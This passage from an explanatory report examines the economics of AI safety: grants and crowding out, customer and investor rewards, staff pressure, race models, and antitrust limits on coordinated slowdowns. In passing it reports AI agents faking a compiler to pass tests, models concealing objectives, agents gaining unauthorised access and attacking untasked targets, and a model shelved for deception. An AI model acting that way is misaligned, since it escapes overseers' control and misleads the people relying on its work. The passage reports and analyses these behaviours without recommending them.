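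Outside research can also lead a developer to spend more. If the university discovers what makes the agents cheat but not how to prevent it, the developer's engineers know where to look. It may then be worth spending a further $5 million on a solution, which had seemed a poor bet before. Teichman found that developers employ separate teams to turn safety ideas into changes to their commercial models, and that outsiders can't learn this work without access to the companies' systems. Published research gives those teams more ideas to apply, but can't easily replace them.

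Former fellows of MATS, a charity-funded training program, now make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. The program may simply have saved those companies the cost of finding and training these researchers, or it may have led them to hire more safety researchers than they otherwise would have, because good candidates were available.

Grants are most likely to crowd out company spending where a developer would have paid for the work itself, as with making a coding agent reliable for customers. Crowding out is less likely for the exploratory research that Trout expects companies to neglect, because there is less company spending to displace. In Tsoy's model, subsidies, which make a company's own safety work cheaper, increase safety investment. Grants to outsiders could still crowd out that investment, because published results may make some of the company's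 own work unnecessary.

No one seems to have measured either effect directly in AI safety. Donors and developers may both spend more on a topic because they are reacting to the same alarming result, so a rise in both doesn't show that one caused the other. A better test would compare similar topics that just won or just missed outside funding. The Alignment Project, which turned down most of its applicants, could provide this comparison. If developers later did less work on the topics that won, that would suggest crowding out, while more work would suggest that outside results had made their own research more productive.

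The collapse of FTX in 2022 offers another test, because it cut off grants for reasons unrelated to the research. If donations had been crowding out company spending, developers should have taken up some of the work that lost funding. Both tests would require developers to disclose their safety spending by topic over several years, using the same definitions. Until they do, donors can reduce the risk of crowding out by choosing work that developers have little reason to fund, such as independent investigations of developers' accidents.

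## Whether customers, investors and staff reward safety

An AI developer has a commercial reason to make its models safer if doing so leads customers to pay more, investors to value the company more highly, or good researchers to prefer working there. Developers probably earn something by preventing errors that paying customers notice. There is much less evidence that anyone rewards them for protecting people who aren't their customers or preventing catastrophes that have never happened. Anthropic's record stock market flotation in November 2026 showed that a company known for safety can raise huge sums, but investors may have been paying for its growth.

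### The private return to safety

The private return to safety is the extra profit a developer earns from a safer product. Suppose 1,000 businesses each pay a developer $1 million a year for a model, and $400,000 of that is profit. If the model leaked one customer's files to another, 50 customers would leave, costing the developer $20 million in annual profit. A project that cuts the yearly chance of such a leak from 30% to 10% is worth 20% × $20 million = $4 million to the developer, so the developer would pay $3 million for it without outside pressure.

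Now suppose criminals use the same model to write fake emails that trick strangers out of $20 million. A project that cut this risk by the same amount would be worth $4 million to the victims, but the developer would gain almost nothing unless a court, a regulator or bad publicity made it pay. Buyers notice wrong answers, leaked files and offensive replies because these disrupt their own business, but they may never hear about the scam emails.

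Buyers can't compare developers' records on harms that have never happened, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. They would suffer from the epidemic along with everyone else, but one company's choice of model barely changes the risk. A buyer that paid an extra $10,000 for a safer model would get only a tiny share of the benefit.

### When the market would supply safety

The argument that the market will supply enough safety by itself has four premises:

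1. Buyers can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one.
2. Buyers bear the harm that an unsafe model causes.
3. Buyers will pay to avoid that harm.
4. The developer that did the safety work receives the payment.

All four hold fairly well for a chatbot that misquotes a shop's refund policy. The shop can test the chatbot before buying it, loses money when the chatbot is wrong, and can switch to a better one.

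Buyers are much worse at judging agents. A customer who ran only the visible tests on Codex's two compilers would have chosen the fake one. Even the seller may not know how safe its model is. Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

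Buyers who can recognise a safer model may still choose a cheaper one. If they pay for safety, the money may go to the company that sold the finished product instead of the developer that trained the underlying model.

### A model of one developer and its clients

Tsoy's model of a developer and its clients, such as travel agencies with chatbots, helps work out how much of that money reaches the developer. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each client separately. Each client adds its own safety training and competes for customers. Tsoy gets similar results when both the developer and its clients are liable for mistakes.

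An agency's cost per booking is

a + b / n^β,

where *n* is the number of examples used for safety training. The cost would be *a* with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost with a single example, and β measures how quickly more examples help. If *a* is $5, *b* is $2 and β is 0.5, then 100 examples give a cost of $5 + $2/10 = $5.20. Halving the extra 20 cents takes four times as many examples.

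Suppose an agency with no close rivals sells a million bookings a year and pays $1 for each example.

| Safety examples | Extra cost per booking | Extra cost per year | Cost of the examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 cents | $200,000 | $100 | $200,100 |
| 1,600 | 5 cents | $50,000 | $1,600 | $51,600 |
| 10,000 | 2 cents | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 40,000 | 1 cent | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

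The agency does best with 10,000 examples. More would prevent further mistakes, but each extra dollar spent on data would save the agency less than a dollar. If it bore only a tenth of the cost of its chatbot's mistakes, *b* would be 20 cents and the agency would do best with about 2,150 examples.

Now suppose the agency has four rivals of the same size that offer similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical). In Tsoy's equations, if only one agency cuts its costs by $1 a booking, it gains about $1.41 for each booking it already sells, because it also wins customers from its rivals. It therefore buys about 12,600 examples. But if all five cut their costs by $1 a booking, competition makes them pass most of the saving on to customers in lower prices, and each keeps only about 38 cents. Their combined profit would be highest if each bought about 5,300 examples.

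The agencies' extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful. If we count the benefit of lower prices to travellers, the best number in this example is about 11,200, close to what the agencies choose. That figure leaves out any harm the mistakes do to travellers, so the ideal number could well be higher than 12,600.

The developer is more likely to spend too little. Suppose another $1 of its safety work would save each of the five agencies 50 cents, or $2.50 in total. If the developer can recover 30% of that through higher fees, it would earn back only 75 cents, so it doesn't spend the dollar. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for the work, but they negotiate separately, and by then the developer has already decided how much to spend.

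How developers charge also affects how much they invest in safety. A fee for each unit of text raises an agency's cost per booking, so the agency sells fewer bookings and uses the model less. With a flat subscription, the developer earns more and invests more in safety. It also invests more when it has more clients, since the same safety work helps all of them. With enough clients, the developer may do so much that the clients stop doing any safety training themselves.

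### Minimum safety rules, and what the model leaves out

A minimum safety rule affects only firms that would otherwise fall below it. In the example, requiring 5,000 examples per agency would change nothing. Requiring 20,000 would make each agency spend another $7,400 to save about $3,700 in accident costs. This would be worthwhile if it also prevented more than about $3,700 of harm to other people.

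In Tsoy's model, a minimum for the agencies never causes the developer to invest less. A minimum for the developer may lead agencies to cut their own safety training, but not by enough to reduce overall safety. The main danger is a rule so strict that agencies stop using the model or the developer leaves the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement.

Laufer and colleagues, however, found in a 2025 model with one developer and one client that a weak safety rule can make the product less safe. Suppose, for example, that the developer does six units of safety work and the client does four. If a new law requires the client to bring the total up to eight, the developer could cut its own work to two units, knowing that the client must supply the other six. The product would then have eight units of safety work instead of ten.

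Tsoy attributes the difference between the results to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Neither result comes from data on real companies, so a government can't assume that a weak rule is harmless. It could guard against harm by setting a minimum for the developer as well as the client.

Tsoy's cost formula describes mistakes common enough for a company to learn from examples. It doesn't cover catastrophic risk, because nobody has past AI catastrophes to train on. The model is therefore a reason to expect decent chatbots from competing travel agencies, but not adequate protection against an epidemic.

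### What customers pay for

Anthropic has promoted itself as a safety-focused developer, and many businesses have bought its models. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

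These figures show that a reputation for safety doesn't drive business customers away in large numbers, but not that it attracts them, because Anthropic's models were also among the most capable. Growth slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects this to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's competing model, Astra. If that is right, customers were reacting to how well the models worked.

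Customers also care about price, and those trying to cut large AI bills may not want to pay extra for safety. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, calling the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

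Some of the cheaper alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that some people also consider them safer. A bank can run one on its own computers without sending customers' data to a developer, but a criminal can download the same model and remove its safeguards. The bank could therefore pay for what it regards as safety while the public became less safe.

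Anthropic's dispute with the US military shows that a customer can also punish a developer for its restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Nolan. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

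Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The restrictions mainly protected people other than the buyer, and the argument for leaving safety to the market is weakest in such cases. Some private customers may have trusted Anthropic more afterwards, but its total revenue isn't enough to tell how many.

A better test would offer similar businesses the same model at different prices, with and without a particular safeguard. If a bank paid 5% more for a version that independent testers had checked for data leaks, that would put a price on one kind of safety. Researchers could then offer a safeguard that protected only people with no connection to the business. The theory predicts that most businesses would pay little for it beyond what it was worth to their reputations.

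### What investors paid for

Before Anthropic went public, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation would mean the market preferred safety to speed. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June. The shares opened at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

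But a high share price doesn't show what investors think of safety, because we don't know how they would have valued the same company if it had been less cautious. Anthropic's record-breaking flotation valued it at $1.5 trillion. If investors would have valued a less cautious Anthropic at $1.6 trillion, its caution cost shareholders $100 billion, whereas if they would have valued it at $1.4 trillion, they paid a $100 billion premium for safety.

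The opposite argument has the same weakness. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, notes that Anthropic's valuation kept rising while its safety commitments weakened. The rating organisation SaferAI lowered its score for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development under certain conditions and also raised $30 billion. Investors evidently didn't abandon the company over these changes, but with revenue growing so quickly, they could have disliked them and still paid more for the shares.

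Investors had plenty of warning about the dangers. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, included more than 90 pages of risks. According to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company disclosed in it that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

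An investor could believe that estimate and still buy the shares. Selling Anthropic shares and buying a supermarket chain's would protect the investor from a scandal at Anthropic but not from human extinction, which would make the supermarket's shares worthless too. The share price therefore gives a developer little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, however well informed its shareholders are.

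Investors have more reason to care about smaller accidents. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described an AI agent going out of control as an operational risk. It could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and a loss of trust among business customers. If such an accident lowered Anthropic's value by 1% from its IPO price, shareholders would lose $15 billion, more than ten times a rough estimate of the company's annual spending on safety research.

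Researchers could measure such losses with an event study, which compares a company's share price after an incident with the movement of the wider market. Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December 2026, too short a time to learn much. Older cases are hard to interpret. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors may have been punishing the error, which would encourage developers to check their products more, or they may have concluded that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which would encourage developers to move faster.

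Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors. It might help customers and regulators, but it would affect the share price only if those risks could eventually cost shareholders money, or if enough investors cared about them for other reasons.

### How much pressure shareholders can apply

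Directors of an ordinary company may feel obliged to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance those interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

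In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Gadinis said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to turn down such an offer.

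Outside shareholders also have few votes. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes. Investors who thought Anthropic was too cautious could sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote the founders.

This structure lets Anthropic give up profit for safety but doesn't require it to. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to provide good corporate governance but not to act as an AI safety body.

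Anthropic faces financial pressure from its spending commitments as well as its shareholders. Rijo reports that it has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. If Anthropic delayed a model for a year to make it safer, it would still owe those payments, even if its shareholders supported the delay. Rivals could also win its customers in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares lower because of the company's public benefit duty. That would make it slightly more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

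Anthropic hasn't slowed down so far. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR published these findings on 5 November, two weeks before the flotation, and investors still bought a record amount of stock. Some may even have bought because of the faster progress.

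### Staff who join for safety, and leave over it

Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so they have some power over their employers. Suppose a developer has 3,000 researchers, and 5% of them would quit if it abandoned its safety work. If each cost $2 million to replace, keeping those 150 people would save $300 million. A developer that cared only about profit might therefore pay for some safety research. But it would choose work that impressed its staff, which might not be the work that reduced the most risk.

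A reputation for safety can help an AI company recruit staff, but the company can lose them if they decide it isn't living up to that reputation. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI, and resigned in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, but described Anthropic's safety work as sincere and hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

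David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies.

If many people followed this advice, developers would find it harder to hire and might have to improve their safety practices to keep staff. But the people most worried about safety would be the most likely to leave. Suppose 20 members of a safety team would object to releasing a dangerous model. If 15 of them resign, only five remain to object to the next release, and the company may replace those who left with people who worry less.

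Former employees can keep some influence from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group. He told Mills that he still gets invitations to speak to current employees about AI safety, and that people at the companies keep asking themselves "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" These doubts could make staff more willing to support a slowdown, but many have evidently stayed despite having them for years.

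Two resignations can't show how much a developer would change to avoid losing more people. Coxon's resignation may have contributed to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which he published soon afterwards, at a time of growing public concern about AI. But METR's review of Anthropic, which covered mid-August to late October, still found rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but many must wait until spring 2027 to sell most of the rest (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Until then, much of their wealth depends on the share price, so they have a financial reason not to criticise the company in public. Once they can sell, they can afford to quit. If Anthropic's safety staff are staying mainly for the money, more of them should leave after that date.

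## How competition affects caution, and whether developers may agree to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI developers said that the industry should improve its models more slowly. Each of their companies could lose customers and investors if it slowed down while its rivals carried on. An agreement to slow down together would remove much of that risk, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, even agreements made for a good cause.

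### When competition becomes a race

Companies are in a race when being first is worth more to them than having a better product. In ordinary competition, a company that arrives late with a better product can still do well. Suppose a developer could release an agent in June with frequent faults or in September with very few. If customers would switch to the more reliable agent in September, the developer benefits from waiting. But waiting would ruin the developer if whoever releases in June keeps nearly all the customers for good.

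Business customers seem to switch between Claude and OpenAI's models as their quality changes, so a lead of a few months doesn't secure the market. But developers also expect AI to take over more of their own research, and the first company to reach that point might gain a permanent lead. The amount of money involved adds to the pressure to compete. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which the leading developers can earn back only by staying ahead of competitors.

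### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

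Suppose a leader has a capability of 0.8, and its rival has a capability of 0.6 and has chosen a safety level of 0.1. The rival scores 0.5, so the leader can choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win. If the rival's capability is 0.75 instead, it scores 0.65, and the leader has to keep its safety level below 0.15 to win. The chance of disaster rises from about 70% to about 85%, although the leader is as capable and well-meaning as before.

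The rival can also cut its own safety, and whether it does depends on how much it minds losing. The model calls this enmity and measures it from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the rival's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to go below 0.2, which gives it less than a 20% chance of a safe win. Letting the leader win is at least as good for the rival, because it gives a 40% chance of an outcome the rival values half as much as its own safe win. In general, when every team knows every capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

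The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these rules when capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the best two are likely to be closer together, and more enmity does so because teams mind losing more. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that it can also be more dangerous when teams know where they stand. Two teams that know they are nearly level will each give up almost all their safety to get ahead, whereas teams that don't know can't be sure that a small cut in safety would change the result.

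Adding teams can sometimes make disaster less likely. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case, only a weak winner cuts corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

These percentages come from a model in which each team chooses its level of safety once, can't react to the others, and faces danger only from the winner, so they aren't forecasts.

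### When the danger itself restrains developers

A developer might be cautious because an accident would hurt it too. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, worked out how large that risk has to be to make developers cautious. In their model, developers choose in each round between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is faster but may cause a setback that wipes out all the developer's gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

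Suppose that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the race is short, so that the final prize matters much more than income along the way. If everyone works unsafely, they reach the prize sooner but keep it only if they avoid a setback. When the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, they would all be better off if everyone worked safely. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe work keeps spreading until the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, competition therefore drives developers to work unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely.

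Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this middle range but can do harm below it, where speed is worth the risk. They consider only the effects on developers. If accidents also hurt other people, the risk above which safe work is better for society falls below 33%, and regulation helps over a wider range. In long races, where the prize is distant and income along the way matters more, safe developers do much better, particularly if others are likely to catch anyone who cuts corners.

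Gan reports on a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026), in which firms choose once how to split their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed. This agrees with the earlier result that extra teams usually add danger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they improve their AI systems at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, there is a continuing chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself by improving its systems only as fast as safety knowledge advances.

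Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed, and that at full speed a firm's development raises its own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%. Each firm's profits then grow by about 10% a year if both race at full speed and 5% if both keep to the safe pace. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so both firms would prefer that they both keep to the safe pace if racing carries a yearly chance of disaster above 5%.

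But a firm whose rival races regardless would give up 20 percentage points of annual growth by pacing, so it will keep racing unless the yearly chance of disaster is above 20%. Between 5% and 20%, both firms will keep pacing if each expects the other to respond in kind, and both will keep racing if neither does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5% less if it slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing, which is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

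The model gives donors and governments another reason to fund alignment research. If safety knowledge advanced at three quarters of the firms' full speed instead of half, the two thresholds in the example would fall from 5% and 20% to 2.5% and 10%. Developers would have less to gain from racing, so they would hold back at lower levels of risk. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that developers may still race even when safety progress is very fast.

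These firms count only their own lost profits. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that killed millions of people would be far too high for the public, but both firms in the example would keep racing.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learned of a close rival could only cut its safety. Information about rivals has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can keep responding to each other. Each can check that the other is holding back, and the threat of starting a race discourages cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find that a long delay between building an AI system and releasing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger secret lead before its rival reacts. Their model seems closer to AI developers' situation, since developers release systems one after another and watch each other closely. But developers also keep their strongest systems private,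 which makes restraint fragile.

### A race in the laboratory

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

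The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would choose safe development more often, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 80% to 90% higher when the opponent had just chosen it.

Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Because the researchers found both patterns after their original predictions failed, another team would need to repeat the experiment to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't show how readily people put strangers in danger. The strongest result does fit Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which one side's restraint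 depends on what it sees the other side doing.

### Restraint and speed in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

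The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that the company would match this commitment.

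This is roughly what the race models predict. Accepting evaluators is a much smaller disadvantage for a developer than falling months behind, so a company can do it without waiting for its rivals, but it promises to slow down only if others do too. Accepting evaluators could still matter a great deal, because evaluators who see models before release can shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive.

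METR's November estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Chan and Huamani report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and thought that much of the increase came from AI helping with the research.

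This acceleration didn't break a promise, since Amodei hadn't offered to slow down alone, and much of the measured progress came before the essay. But the acceleration shows that a sincere wish for a slower industry may do little to change one company's behaviour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

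Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable precaution, since publishing a faster research method would help every developer move faster. But it makes it harder for rivals to judge how fast Anthropic is moving, which they need to know before they can safely slow down.

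Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

Shelving the release is better evidence of restraint than an essay, because OpenAI did it while competitors were selling strong models. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up profit to protect strangers. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and two months after the Hugging Face breach, another incident could have been very expensive. The cost of shelving it was also limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release also doesn't stop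 a company from using the model internally or continuing the research behind it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but Altman's quick response on evaluators fits it. This should work best for practices that are cheap and easy to see. Recruits can tell whether a company has outside evaluators, for example, but not whether it has slowed its research by a fifth.

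### What an agreement could change

Suppose two developers would each earn $60 billion if both slowed down and $50 billion if both raced, because racing makes an expensive accident more likely. If only one raced, it would earn $75 billion and the other $30 billion. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each earns $10 billion less than if both had slowed down. An agreement that fined a developer $25 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both.

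The agreement might not need a fine. If racing alone brought in only $55 billion, neither developer would want to race while the other held back. Each would need only good evidence that the other had slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this case falls in the middle range of danger, where firms can sustain restraint by watching each other. At lower levels of danger, talking would not be enough without a penalty.

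More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in September urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The AI Daily Brief reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta AI. According to the letter, competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Senior people at rival companies evidently share this view, although signing a letter requires little of them.

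### Why such an agreement may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court might be suspicious of a slowdown because the developers, as in the example, gain by cooperating. Two bakers who agreed to raise their prices would also gain, but their customers would pay more. An agreement to release better models later deprives customers of something they want, even if it also makes other people safer.

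American courts have been wary of accepting safety as a reason to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society whose rule stopped engineers from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that a trade group can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Slowdown agreements can make people less safe. In 1969 the US government sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. A promise by AI developers not to compete on safeguards could do similar damage. An agreement to share a test for dangerous behaviour is easier to defend than one that sets a release date, and an agreement on prices would be indefensible.

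Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The alleged harm is that paid subscribers might get less for their money if the companies improved their models more slowly (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

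The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Companies are generally free to slow down separately, even if each does so because it expects the others to follow. Publicly saying that everyone should slow down is not an agreement, though a court might treat it as evidence of one. METR's finding may help Anthropic, since it is hard to argue that a slowdown harmed customers while the company was speeding up.

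Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because customers who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, they would lose $240 million and could recover $720 million. A company's lawyers might reasonably tell its safety staff to avoid joint meetings until the law is clearer.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" because it suspects the companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse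 and suggests a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

The suspicion that safety rules protect established companies is reasonable, but it fits some rules better than others. An expensive licence for every new developer would protect them. A limit on only the most capable models would mainly restrain the leaders and give smaller companies time to catch up, though it could still help the leaders if it saved them money on research or let them raise prices together. A useful antitrust waiver would therefore cover specified safety measures, require a regulator to attend the companies' discussions, expire after a set time, and exclude agreements about prices or customers.

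For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a small group of antitrust experts in November. They considered whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

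Existing law offers companies some protection. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. They can also register a joint research project, which limits any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Registration would suit five developers sharing the cost of a safety method, like the $150 million project in the first section. It gives much less protection to a promise to do less research outside the project, which is the whole purpose of a slowdown. The experts' view is therefore more encouraging for shared alignment research than for limits on capability.

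A waiver from the US government also wouldn't cover companies in Europe, where they sell their models too. Constantin points out that they have nobody to ask for a waiver there.

### Limits set by law

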